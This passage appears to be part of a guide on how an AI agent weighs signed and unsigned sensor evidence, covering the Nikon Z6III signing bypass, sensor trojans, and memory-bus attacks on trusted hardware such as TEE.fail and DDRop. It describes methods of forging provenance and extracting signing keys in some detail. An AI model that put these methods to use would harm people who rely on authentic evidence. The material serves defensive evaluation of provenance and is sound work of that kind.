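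But a forger who knows the limits can stay within them. The Paris jumps stood out because they added several degrees in the evening. A more patient forger could wait for a day when the temperature would peak just below a threshold that pays out, then warm the sensor gently in mid-afternoon. Genuine events can also fail the test, since a storm can change the temperature by several degrees within minutes. If a reading is implausible, the agent should therefore run another check before rejecting the report.

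Neighbouring sensors provide a stronger check. For a station reading T and neighbours T₁ to Tₙ, the agent computes

d = T − median(T₁, …, Tₙ)

and compares d with its usual range for that hour and season. Suppose the station at Charles de Gaulle normally stays within a degree of its neighbours. If they remained near 17°C on the evening of 15 April, d was about five degrees. The agent needs access to the other stations and enough history to know what is normal, and a slow, slight change could still go unnoticed. It must also make sure that the neighbours are real. On an open network, an attacker could invent several unsigned stations and use them to discredit a true reading.

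An agent can check a camera's view of a gate against a second camera on the other side and against the recorded positions of trucks that drive through. The second camera should have a different view, because one large printed image could cover two cameras on the same pole.

A different kind of sensor at the same place forces the forger to imitate two physical effects, unless one trick produces both. In Paris, the humidity readings also fell abruptly on 15 April. The drop made Hallali more suspicious, but a simple consistency check might have counted it as confirmation of the temperature reading. Heating air from 16.9°C to 21.9°C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, so a hairdryer would change both readings consistently. The gate camera is better paired with a switch on the latch, because holding a photograph in front of the lens doesn't affect the switch.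 Somebody must install, maintain and protect the switch, and a forger who can reach the latch may be able to operate it by hand.

Liu and colleagues considered other additions to a camera. Thermal sensors can help reconstruct scenes that contain people, whose temperature varies little, but those in current phones have poor resolution at a distance. Two lenses side by side can measure depth as a pair of eyes does, though such devices were still rare and their accuracy was unclear.

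When a person is holding the camera, the agent can make an unpredictable request. For example, it could ask the gatekeeper to film himself pushing the gate halfway shut and walking around its free end. Some face-recognition systems already ask users to perform random actions. If the agent chooses at random among N requests and a forger has prepared recordings for k of them, the forger has a suitable recording with probability k/N, which is 5% for ten recordings and 200 possible requests.

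The request has to change the part of the scene that matters. Asking the gatekeeper to hold up three fingers would achieve little, because he could do that in front of a screen showing an open gate. A forger might also generate the requested video with AI and film it from a screen. A short deadline makes this harder but will help less as video generation gets faster, so the agent should also ask for depth data. Each request also takes the gatekeeper's time, and he may be busy when it arrives. For an unattended camera, the agent could flash a lamp on the gatepost in a random pattern and look for that pattern in the footage. This would expose a print or an old recording, but not a forger who watches the lamp and copies its pattern onto a screen.

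The agent can also send someone to look. A technician may find a scorched housing, a moved bracket or a tripod mark in front of the lens, none of which would appear in any message. The visit requires travel and working time, and usually comes after the decision. By the time Météo-France had examined its instrument, Polymarket had paid the winners. A technician who arrives at 16:00 also cannot tell whether the gate was open at 14:02, and a careful forger will have removed the props. Visits are most useful when the agent can postpone an action or reverse it. If the agent also has a random sample of ordinary reports inspected soon after they arrive, it gradually learns how often signed reports from that site are wrong, which it needs to know to weigh the next one.

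## Handling a stolen key or a deceived signer

Attackers can stage a scene for equipment that is working correctly, but they can also attack the equipment itself. They can copy the signing key and use it on their own computer. They can leave the key where it is and get the device to sign data it did not capture. Or they can corrupt the sensor, or the software that reads it, so that an intact signing component receives false data and signs it. These three attacks look the same to an agent checking signatures, because in each case the hash matches, the signature verifies and the certificate leads to an authority on the trust list.

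The repair depends on the fault, though. If a thief has copied the gate camera's key, the yard can have the certificate revoked and give the camera a new key. If the camera's software signs pictures it didn't take, the maker has to fix the software, because attackers can misuse a new key in the same way. If the sensor is corrupt, someone has to replace it. The certificate authority may see no reason to revoke anything, since the key is safe and the signing component worked correctly.

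The camera's own records can sometimes show which of these has happened, provided attackers can't edit them. Suppose the camera numbers its messages and keeps a list of everything it has signed. A thief with a copied key must number each false message, and sooner or later the camera uses the same number. Two valid messages numbered 5,102 with different contents suggest that the key exists in two places. If someone tricked the camera into signing a picture, the picture is on the list but matches no exposure by the image sensor. If the sensor is corrupted, the camera's records all agree, and only outside evidence, such as the switch on the latch, can reveal the fault.

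### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon's firmware 2.00 for the Z6III camera, released on 27 August 2025, included the Nikon Authenticity Service. Nikon (2025) aimed the service mainly at news organisations and said it would let users "prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera". Owners registered online and loaded a certificate onto the camera, which then attached Content Credentials to its pictures.

Adam Horshack, a photographer, took a week to get around the Nikon Z6III's photo signing. On 3 September, posting as snapsy (2025) in the forum thread *Z6III Firmware 2.00 now available*, he reported that the camera could sign photographs it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes the test. Horshack had two Z6III cameras and had loaded a certificate onto only one. He used the other to photograph a graphic reading "Hacked by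 Horshack!", then moved the memory card to the certified camera. That camera's multiple-exposure mode can overlay a new picture on a raw file from the card. He chose the other camera's file as the first exposure and took the second with the lens cap on. The certified camera signed the result, which was the first picture plus a black frame, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's verification site accepted the file.

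Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and had suspended the service by the next day, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). Horshack then wrote a program that encodes any digital image in Nikon's raw format, and had his camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. He did this without breaking the cryptography or extracting the key from the camera.

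Later that month Nikon told users that it would invalidate every certificate issued between launch and suspension. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces the email, which warned that credentials on existing pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Honest photographers lost their proof too, but the flaw had been in the firmware since the service launched, so even the earliest signatures were unsafe.

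Revoking the certificates did not by itself stop cameras from signing files or validation tools from accepting them. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that a camera kept its certificate and went on signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service. The available validation tools could check for revocation but did not do so by default, so they kept accepting the files. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures correctly failed. He asked the developers of c2patool, a widely available validator, to make the check automatic. A commentary in heise online's *Photo news* said the damage was probably minor because few people used Content Credentials yet, and suggested that camera makers test one another's firmware before release.

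The service had still not returned on 25 August 2026, according to *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (Nikon Rumors, 2026). Nikon released firmware 2.01 on 14 October, but the changes listed in *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (Nikon Rumors, 2026) include nothing about the service or the multiple-exposure mode.

Anyone building an agent on C2PA's code library should check its revocation settings. Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.85.2* (2026) has a policy setting that determines whether the software fetches a certificate's status at all. In Docs.rs' *c2pa-crypto 0.8.2*, a related package, a failed fetch produces an empty result instead of an error. That result contains no revocation date, and neither does the result for a certificate in good standing, so a carelessly written program could confuse the two. The library has a separate status for certificates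 it has confirmed as not revoked, and the agent should accept only that status as a pass.

### Local signing and data centres

Horshack could not copy the key, but he could misuse it because he owned the cameras. Young and colleagues divide the problem of secure local signing into storing the key, generating the signed statement and protecting the inputs to both. Existing technology can handle the first two fairly well, but the inputs are harder to protect. The Z6III failed to protect them because its signing software did not check where the picture data came from.

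For personal computers, Young and colleagues suggest secure channels from the sensors, a fixed list of programs that may request a signature, and a ban on statements that users write themselves. They think this would require rebuilding most applications. The agent's own checking software is similarly vulnerable on a machine that someone else controls, since an intruder could change the validator's result from "invalid" to "valid" before it reaches the agent.

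A company that generates and signs an image in its own data centre can keep outsiders away from the inputs. It can also correct a flaw on all its servers at once, while Nikon had to wait for each owner to connect. Researchers have extracted keys from server processors, but an attacker usually has to get past a data centre's professional staff first. However, evidence about the physical world, such as the state of the north gate, has to start at a local device, and Young and colleagues accept that some of these devices must work without a connection.

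### Signing inside the sensor

In cameras such as Leica's and Sony's, the image sensor sends its data over an internal wire to the main processor, which signs them. A skilled attacker could replace the data on that wire, according to PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos*. *In-sensor cryptographic signature generation* (Cardes, Bürgel and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip from ETH Zurich and its partners that prevents this by combining the sensor, a unit that continuously hashes pieces of the recording, and a unit that signs the hashes on a single piece of silicon. The system then uploads the signed hashes to a public register, so anyone can later compare them with the recording.

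The chip is a prototype that records voltages from heart cells, not pictures. IOB, the Basel eye-research institute that co-developed it, expects in *As deepfakes rise, a chip could bring back trust* (2026) that the design can be scaled up for cameras and phones. Device makers would have to redesign their sensors to use it, whereas they can add ordinary Content Credentials with a firmware update.

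This design removes one of the three failures, the deceived signer. Horshack's method would not work because the signing unit takes data only from the sensor beside it, not from a file on a memory card.

Copying the key becomes harder but not impossible. Cardes argues in *Chips designed to help identify deepfakes* (Wevolver, 2026), a republished ETH Zurich press text, that forgers would have to attack the chip physically, making it practically impossible to mass-produce fakes for social media. This is less reassuring for a freight yard, where a thief needs only one false picture and may have all night alone with the camera.

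Felix Franke, another of the developers, says in the same text that it barely matters whether the people and technology that process and transmit the data are trustworthy. That is true after the chip signs, because the hashes no longer match if the camera's firmware alters the picture. Harmless processing changes the hashes too, so the agent needs either the original sensor data or a second signature on the developed picture, as in Apple's design. But the agent still has to trust the sensor and everyone who helped make it.

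### Corrupted sensors

In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) tested what can happen when that trust is misplaced. With technical support from the vendor, they put malware into a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The malware lay dormant until the researchers sent it a light signal, which worked from up to 300 feet away. It could then add objects to the sensor's output or remove them. On an autonomous vehicle running its normal software, the malware caused an emergency stop, an aborted mission and a collision with an obstacle it had hidden.

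The vehicle also had working cameras, and it crashed even though its software combined their data with the LiDAR's. Hallyburton and Pajic think the software relied heavily on the LiDAR for the shape and position of obstacles. An agent that gives signed reports strict priority over unsigned ones could make the same mistake, however many good unsigned reports it receives.

Makers often sign the firmware of such sensors, but a supplier's employee can insert malicious code before the maker signs it. Signatures also tend to leave out calibration tables and settings, which affect the readings. Hallyburton and Pajic recommend that sensors attest to the code they are running, though this practice is not yet standard. Attestation would reveal an unauthorised change, but not code that was malicious when the maker approved it.

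Attackers can tamper with a sensor without touching its code. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added or altered a few ordinary components in the analog circuitry, which carries a sensor's signal before it becomes numbers. A physical signal, such as a sound or a laser, activates the change. The sensor then reports a fixed false value, reports varying values the attacker chooses, or stops working. In tests on 14 sensors of six physical types, activation succeeded more than 95% of the time on average, and before activation the sensors behaved almost exactly like unaltered ones. A firmware hash would not reveal the tampering. A chip that signs inside the sensor would sign the false numbers, because the signal is altered before the chip hashes the data.

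Both teams planted the tampering themselves, so their results show that it can work but not how common it is. An attacker needs access to the supply chain or to the people who service the sensor. At the yard, a bribed technician is probably a bigger worry than a malicious chip factory.

Because the tampering stays dormant, a sensor that has been right for a year may still be compromised. The before-and-after test that Vavrek and colleagues proposed for radiation detectors would also miss tampering that was already there during the first run and wasn't activated during the second. The agent's best protection is a second sensor of a different kind, from a different maker.

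### Revising beliefs after a compromise notice

An agent usually learns of these failures after it has used the evidence. One of Horshack's pictures would have passed a check on the day he made it, and nothing would have prompted the agent to check again. The agent should therefore regularly re-check the certificates behind any beliefs it still uses. Its owner should also follow the makers' security notices, since a corrupted sensor may never lead to a revocation.

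In an invented case, the yard's agent logs 400 observations between 1 and 20 October. On 21 October the maker of the gate camera revokes its certificate and announces that firmware 3.2 lets anyone with access to the memory card make the camera sign pictures it did not take. A researcher had discovered the flaw on 18 October. The yard's camera had installed the firmware at 06:00 on 9 October.

The agent stops giving weight to the camera's new signatures and searches its log for every entry that depends on the old ones. It finds 160 observations signed with the camera's certificate and 12 unsigned summaries that another program wrote from the camera's pictures. A search for the certificate alone would have missed the summaries. The agent can trace them only if it recorded each entry's sources when it made the entry.

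| Observations in the log | Number | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned, with no link to the camera | 138 | Leaves them alone |
| Signed by other devices | 90 | Leaves them alone, after confirming that none has the same flaw |
| Signed by the camera, with an independent time-stamp from before 06:00 on 9 October | 88 | Keeps them as signed evidence |
| Signed by the camera, with an earlier date from the camera's clock only | 8 | Re-scores them as unsigned |
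| Signed by the camera after the update | 64 | Re-scores them as unsigned |
| Unsigned summaries of the camera's pictures | 12 | Recalculates the 7 that use a re-scored picture |

The cut-off is the moment when someone could first have used the flaw. If the agent used the date of discovery instead, it would keep the 50 of the 64 later observations that arrived before 18 October, including any forgeries among them. The validation software may not apply the right cut-off by itself. According to Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.82.1*, C2PA's library judges revocation by the current time only when there is no independently attested signing time. If the authority gives 21 October as the revocation date, a forgery with a genuine time-stamp from 14 October could still pass.

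The eight observations dated only by the camera reached the agent on the afternoon of 9 October, after a network failure. They may well be genuine, but someone who used the flaw that morning could have set the camera's clock back. Cameras can also get times wrong without an attacker. Horshack, again as snapsy, found that the Z6III read its certificate's start time as local time instead of Greenwich Mean Time, so it began adding credentials at the wrong hour.

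Other failures need different cut-offs. If a thief copied the key, the cut-off is the earliest time the thief could have had it, which may be hard to establish. If somebody corrupted the sensor at the factory, the cut-off is the day the yard bought the sensor, and the agent would have to re-score all 160 observations.

Most of the 72 re-scored observations are probably true. If the agent treated them all as false, an attacker could make it reject true reports by provoking a revocation. Suppose the agent gives the message "gate open" a likelihood ratio of 40 when it is signed and 3 when it is unsigned. If it considered open and closed equally likely beforehand, re-scoring the message as unsigned lowers its confidence that the gate was open from 40/41, or about 98%, to 3/4, or 75%. The message is still some evidence that the gate was open, though 75% may be too low to send a truck.

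The agent then compares the 72 with the rest of its log. The latch switch or the trucks' positions support 45 of them, so the agent keeps those beliefs. Another 20 have no other support, so the agent marks them as uncertain. The last seven conflict with other evidence, and all come from the early hours of 14 October, when the camera showed a full row of containers while the weighbridge recorded a loaded truck leaving. The agent should now suspect that someone used the flaw that night, and even a ratio of 3 is too high for those pictures. If a thief chose them, they would look the same whether or not the containers were there, so their ratio is 1 and the agent should ignore them.

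Finally, the agent reviews the actions it took based on the 27 beliefs that lost their support, and finds nine. Five were detours for trucks, which used some extra fuel and need no correction. Three were storage bills, which the yard can reissue if the containers had already gone. For the ninth, the agent cancelled a guard's patrol on 14 October because the camera showed a quiet yard. The agent can't undo that, but it should ask someone to count the containers before it deals with the bills.

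## Judging dependence on one maker's trusted hardware

A second sensor from a different maker protects the agent only if the two sensors don't share an underlying dependency. Suppose the yard adds a road camera from another company. Both camera companies interpret their pictures on servers and sign the results there. The companies share no staff, code or premises, but both servers have Intel processors, and the agent accepts the reports because the processors attest that the right software is running. Anyone who can forge an Intel attestation can forge a report from either camera.

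Companies use trusted execution environments for such work to divide control. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) distinguishes the party that runs the chip, such as a cloud provider, from the processor maker that secures it and the customer who controls the data. The server's owner should be unable to change "closed" to "open" before the software signs it, but everyone has to trust the processor maker.

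*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that each processor holds a secret that yields the key for signing its attestations. The maker knows the key or the secret behind it, and issues a certificate that leads up to the maker's own root. Intel also supplies the revocation lists and the data on its platforms' security status. An agent checking an Intel attestation therefore relies on one company for the chip, the certificate and any warning of a security problem. AMD likewise distributes certificates that lead to its own root key, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026).

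There are few makers to choose from. Arm has a competing design, but Sakurai had to test it on an emulator because no production hardware was available. Products with different names can also share a component. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while its TDX protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Chuang, Seto and colleagues point out in *TEE.fail* that attestation for both relies on the same Intel-signed program.

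Since the maker knows the secrets, it could forge an attestation, just as the Americans could have forged data from their seismic stations. A government might also force the maker to help with a forgery. A treaty monitor has to take this risk into account, though a freight yard can probably ignore it.

### Keys read from the memory bus

A server's memory sits outside the processor, and data travel between the two over wires called the memory bus. According to ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, the processor decrypts data as it reads them from memory and works on them unencrypted inside the protected environment. Someone who taps the bus sees only ciphertext, but in 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could use that ciphertext to recover protected data.

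The weakness is that server processors encrypt memory deterministically. For a key K, an address a and data m, the memory holds

c = E(K, a, m)

so the same data at the same address always give the same c. Suppose the road camera's server stores the state of the gate at one address. An observer who taps the bus and can also see the gate notes which ciphertext appears when it is open and which when it is closed. From then on the observer can read the gate's state from the bus without knowing K. Intel's older SGX for personal computers avoided this by mixing in a value that changed with every write, but it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. The server version supports up to a terabyte and gives up that protection.

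Chuang and colleagues used the repetition to steal signing keys. For each signature, the software picks a secret number k and multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, it first fills a table with multiples of the point, then works through k a few bits at a time and looks up one entry for each group of bits. The researchers recorded the ciphertexts of the table entries and matched them with the ciphertexts that appeared during the lookups. Each match revealed a few bits of k. The finished signature (r, s) satisfies

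s = (z + r·d) / k (mod n)

where z is the hash of the signed message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Once k is known, d is the only unknown:

d = (s·k − z) / r (mod n)

A single signature therefore gives away the key.

The researchers, mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, published the work in two stages. The first, published on 30 September 2025, was WireTap, an attack on SGX on servers with the older DDR4 memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack costs under $1,000 and takes under 45 minutes. The researchers used the stolen key to forge reports that passed Intel's own verification library. With one of these reports, they joined a test network of Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, and received the secret seed that its nodes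 share.

TEE.fail followed on 28 October and extended the attack to the newer DDR5 memory and to TDX. Earlier work had put the cost of tapping a memory bus at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues again spent less than $1,000, using tweezers, a soldering iron and outdated logic analysers, which record electrical signals. They inserted a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot, and modified the operating system so that the data they wanted passed through the board. They took keys from machines with "UpToDate" status, Intel's highest rating, so an agent that insisted on fully patched machines would still have accepted evidence forged with those keys.

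Nvidia's graphics processors produce their own attestations, which customers use to check that an AI model is running in protected hardware. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the Intel report for a server, they could present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as if it came from that server. They then ran the work without any protection. The Nvidia attestation was genuine, but it didn't show which computer contained the graphics processor. If the yard's agent buys picture analysis from a service that relies on these attestations, it could receive answers from altered software with a valid Nvidia attestation attached.

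AMD fared somewhat better than Intel, whose attestation keys pass through main memory, where the interposer can expose them. Nobody has reported extracting AMD's attestation keys this way. But Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from an ordinary cryptographic program inside an AMD protected machine. A sensor company that signs its readings with such a program could lose its key even if AMD's attestation key stayed safe.

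### The makers' reply

Both makers responded that their products don't promise protection against the attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel also told the researchers that it couldn't fix the memory encryption with a microcode update, so existing processors will remain vulnerable permanently.

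The reply is reasonable for a server in a well-guarded data centre, where an outsider would have to get equipment past the guards and install it in the right machine without the staff noticing. A dishonest technician would have an easier job. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) also lists tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement as ways to gain physical access.

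The reply doesn't protect the agent when the attacker owns the machine. Suppose the road camera's company keeps its server on its own premises and a haulier bribes it to report the gate open. The agent wanted an attestation so that it wouldn't have to trust this company, but the company can open the case, steal the key and sign whatever it likes. Chuang and colleagues found this mismatch in practice. Many applications use this hardware to avoid trusting an operator, while the makers count on the operator to guard it. An attestation therefore supports the claim "this software is running on a genuine chip" only if the agent also has reason to think that nobody has tampered with the machine.

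### New attacks in 2026

De Meulemeester and colleagues published DDRop in September 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first interposer attack to interfere actively with DDR5 memory, whereas TEE.fail only observed it passively. The parts for the interposer cost $159. It makes the memory module discard a write and suppresses the resulting error signal, so the processor later reads old data as if they were new. The old data decrypt correctly, and the processor cannot check their age.

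On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to give their own virtual machine access to memory it should never reach. They overwrote the record of what software the machine had started with, and TDX then issued a valid report containing the false record. They stole no key, so there was none to revoke. The attacker needs physical access to the server once, for a few minutes, and can do the rest through software.

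Two other attacks on AMD need no interposer, so the makers' reply about physical access doesn't cover them. In one, Shen and Qin ran their own code on the security processor of an EPYC Milan chip and extracted the root secret behind the chip's attestation keys. Milan was the first generation of AMD server chips with SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX. The owner of such a chip can load old, vulnerable firmware, take the secret and forge a report for any later firmware version. AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack begins with a flaw it had already disclosed. But AMD cannot change the flawed code after manufacture, so the disclosure does little to protect an agent receiving reports from a stranger's Milan server.

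The other attack, *Mior* (2026), interferes with an AMD server's start-up. The security processor normally fills in a table recording who owns each part of memory. Researchers at ETH Zurich redirected those writes to a graphics card they controlled, leaving part of the real table blank. They could then alter protected memory and make a malicious virtual machine's reports describe a harmless one. An attacker needs control of the server's start-up firmware and its hypervisor, the program that manages its virtual machines. Under AMD's own threat model, both may be hostile. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team tested one Zen 5 chip and that the memory-access test worked in all 1,000 attempts. AMD lists security firmware dated 12 August and planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware in December. Server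 owners still have to install the firmware.

An agent can receive a genuine attestation report and still be wrong about which machine it is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could divert a connection that depends on attestation to a compromised machine while the client believed it had checked a legitimate one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

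Better hardware will take time. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building protection into the back of its silicon, but the chip pictured in the article is a Versal, not an EPYC server processor. Shielding the chip also wouldn't protect the wires to separate memory modules. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

### What the agent's owner can do

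The most direct remedy is proof of physical custody. The organisation that keeps a server signs a certificate containing the processor's unique identifier. The agent checks the maker's attestation as usual, then compares the identifier in it with the one in the organisation's certificate. A thief who takes an attestation key from another machine fails this test, because the maker's certificate ties the stolen key to the chip it came from. Sakurai's prototype works with Intel, AMD and Arm designs and adds about five milliseconds to an Intel attestation check.

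Intel now offers a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors. Intel still treats interposers as out of scope, but customers can find out who is responsible for keeping them off a machine. AMD has a special attestation key that identifies the cloud provider, but in principle only if the provider is registered with AMD. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of several organisations, sends witnesses to confirm where a machine is. This helps when the owner's word isn't enough, but it takes much more work.

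These certificates are only as reliable as the custodian's security and staff. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. A custody certificate from the bribed camera company would be accurate but useless as evidence.

The agent can therefore limit itself to operators it has reason to trust. The WireTap researchers recommended this to the networks they attacked, and according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response either already had such controls or added them. A yard with a dozen suppliers loses little by keeping a list of trusted ones, but an open network that does this can no longer let strangers join, which was often why it used attestation.

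Requiring agreement between an Intel server and an AMD server protects against a leak of either maker's keys. But DDRop interferes with both makers' memory, so one dishonest custodian with both servers could attack both. The servers therefore also need separate custodians. If different operators run the same software on the same picture, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result, though each additional operator is another place from which secrets can leak. Neither server can correct a staged picture.

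Replacing keys more often gives limited protection. AMD already changes a chip's key when its firmware version rises, using a hash chain like Galileo's, so old firmware cannot compute the keys for newer versions. But Shen and Qin extracted the secret at the start of the chain, from which every version's key can be computed. An owner who can extract an Intel key in about 15 minutes can also extract its replacement. Changing keys daily would mainly limit a thief who had access to the server for one evening and left nothing behind.

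Some tasks don't need trusted hardware. The agent could ask for the camera's signed picture and interpret it on its own computer, though this requires more data and computing, and the supplier may refuse if the picture is confidential. Several parties could also each add their own signing unit, as Simmons proposed for the test-ban stations. Research groups are working on open processor designs that would resist physical attack without a trusted maker, but these are years away.

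### Mapping the shared roots

Before counting agreement between signed reports as confirmation, the agent's owner should map what they depend on.

1. List every signed source that bears on the decision, including servers that process another device's data.

2. Trace each source to the maker of its trusted hardware, the certificate authority, the firmware supplier and the custodian, meaning whoever can open the case. Suppliers often sell the same equipment under several brands, so the label isn't enough.

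3. Mark every entry that appears more than once. Treat unknown entries as shared until someone has checked them.

4. Find the smallest number of entries that together cover every source. This is the number of distinct roots, since it is the fewest failures that could make all the reports false.

Suppose the yard buys six sensors under six brand names. Each sensor sends its readings to its own server, which creates a signing key. The agent accepts the key if a processor attests that the server runs the right software.

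| Sensor | Hardware maker | Certificate authority | Firmware supplier | Custodian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate camera | Intel | Intel | Firm A | Yard office |
| Road camera | Intel | Intel | Firm B | Hosting company |
| Weighbridge | Intel | Intel | Firm C | Yard office |
| Container-tag reader | Intel | Intel | Firm B | Hosting company |
| Latch switch | AMD | AMD | Firm A | Yard office |
| Truck tracker | AMD | AMD | Firm D | Hosting company |

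No single entry covers all six sensors, but Intel and AMD together do, so there are two roots. Four of the six sensors depend on Intel. If the agent accepts any genuine Intel processor, a thief can buy a suitable server, extract its key at home and forge those four reports. A majority vote would then give the thief control of what the agent believes about the gate.

The owner can easily prevent this by recording the identifiers of the six processors and rejecting all others. The thief then has to reach the listed servers. There are still two roots, because the yard office and the hosting company together hold all the servers, but neither holds a majority. The owner also still depends on Intel, since someone with its root key could issue a certificate for any identifier.

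Adding a seventh sensor on an Intel server at the hosting company would leave the count at two. Replacing the truck tracker with one that the haulier keeps, and that signs with its own key under the haulier's certificate, would raise it to three. The owner can use the count to see which purchase would add independent evidence, but it doesn't give the agent a degree of belief, which also depends on how likely each root is to fail.

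## Reading unsigned evidence and missing signatures

Most messages that reach the yard's agent are unsigned, so they have no roots to map. For example, the gatekeeper texts that he closed the gate at 13:50, or a driver sends a photograph of the queue. The agent can weigh these reports by likelihood ratio, as it weighs signed ones.

Suppose the agent has compared the gatekeeper's past texts with the latch switch and found that he reported the gate closed 95% of the time when it was closed and 1% of the time when it was open. His text "closed" then has a ratio of 95, more than twice the 40 that the agent gave the signed camera message in the revocation example. But anyone can send a text in his name. If forgers send a false "closed" 4% of the time when the gate is open, the ratio falls to about 0.95/0.05, or 19. Calling him back on a known number would therefore help the agent more than another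 year of accurate texts.

Detail in a report is useful if a forger would find it hard to supply. AI has made visual detail easy to fake, so a sharp picture with realistic rust on the hinges is weak evidence. A container number in the background is better, because the agent can compare it with the yard's records. A stranger guessing among 300 containers will usually give the wrong number, though an employee would know the right one.

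Agreement between sources helps when they learned the fact separately. A driver who saw the closed gate adds something to the gatekeeper's text, but one repeating what the gatekeeper told him does not. The stations around Charles de Gaulle were useful for this reason, signed or not. Physical checks, such as comparing shadows with the sun's position, also work with or without a signature.

The agent can also run software that looks for signs of AI generation. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*, which summarises the Microsoft study by Young and colleagues, reports that proprietary detectors are roughly 95% accurate when nobody is trying to fool them, and that free ones are less than 70% accurate. If a detector is equally accurate on real and fake pictures, a verdict of "real" has a likelihood ratio of 19 at 95% accuracy but only 2.3 at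 70%. Sophisticated attacks can push some detectors below 30%, and under the same assumption, a verdict of "real" then makes the picture more likely to be fake.

### What a missing signature is worth

The absence of a signature is also evidence. Let g be the share of genuine images that arrive with a valid credential stating that a camera took them, and f the share of fakes that do. The likelihood ratio for a missing signature is

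P(no signature | genuine) / P(no signature | fake) = (1 − g) / (1 − f)

If 5% of genuine images and 0.5% of fakes arrive signed, the ratio is 0.95/0.995, or about 0.95. An agent that was 80% sure an image was genuine would still be 79% sure after noticing that it had no signature. If 90% of genuine images arrive signed and the rate for fakes is still 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.10. The odds then fall tenfold, and the agent's confidence drops from 80% to 29%.

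A signature can be strong evidence even when its absence is weak evidence. In the 5% case, a valid signature has a ratio of 5/0.5, or 10. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a credential evidence of provenance when present and "silent when absent". The claim about absence is nearly right at 5% but badly wrong at 90%.

The value of g depends on the channel as well as the camera. If photographers sign 90% of genuine images but a website removes 90% of credentials, only 9% of genuine images arrive signed and the ratio rises back to 0.91. If the website removes all credentials, the ratio is 1 regardless of how many images were signed.

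AI companies complicate the calculation by attaching credentials that identify their pictures as synthetic. If 30% of fakes arrived with such a label and 5% of genuine images arrived with a camera credential, finding no credential would be weak evidence that an image is genuine, with a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. This holds only if nobody has tried to disguise the fakes, because a deceiver would remove the label. People already tend to trust whatever has no AI label, a mistake Lynch and Hanna call "the implied truth effect".

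### How many genuine images arrive signed

An agent has to infer g from what cameras and platforms do, and g is still low for pictures from the public. Google's Pixel 10 phones attach credentials to every JPEG photo taken in their camera app, but users of Apple's iPhone 18 Pro have to choose the signing mode. Sony opened its service to individual photographers on 2 December 2026, according to Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. Leica builds signing into several cameras, and Canon offers it to news organisations. Nikon's service is still suspended, and Fujifilm and Panasonic have not released one.

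Many credentials are then lost when files are shared. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a Content Credential and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that users had to click to see.

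Platforms have since become better at labelling. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found in its first audit that five platforms had correctly labelled 169 of 516 AI posts. Its March 2026 audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Labelling also depended on which AI tool made the content. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models, but Meta did not seem to attach credentials to output from its own AI site.

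These audits checked whether platforms showed labels and did not test whether the credential stayed in the file. A platform can read a credential on upload, show a label and discard the credential, so an agent that downloads the file finds no credential. For pictures taken from social media, the agent should therefore use a ratio very close to 1.

That may change soon. Young and colleagues describe a Californian law that will require large platforms to retain provenance data from January 2027, where technically feasible. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones produced for sale in the state must let users add this data. The agent's owner should therefore remeasure g every few months, separately for each channel.

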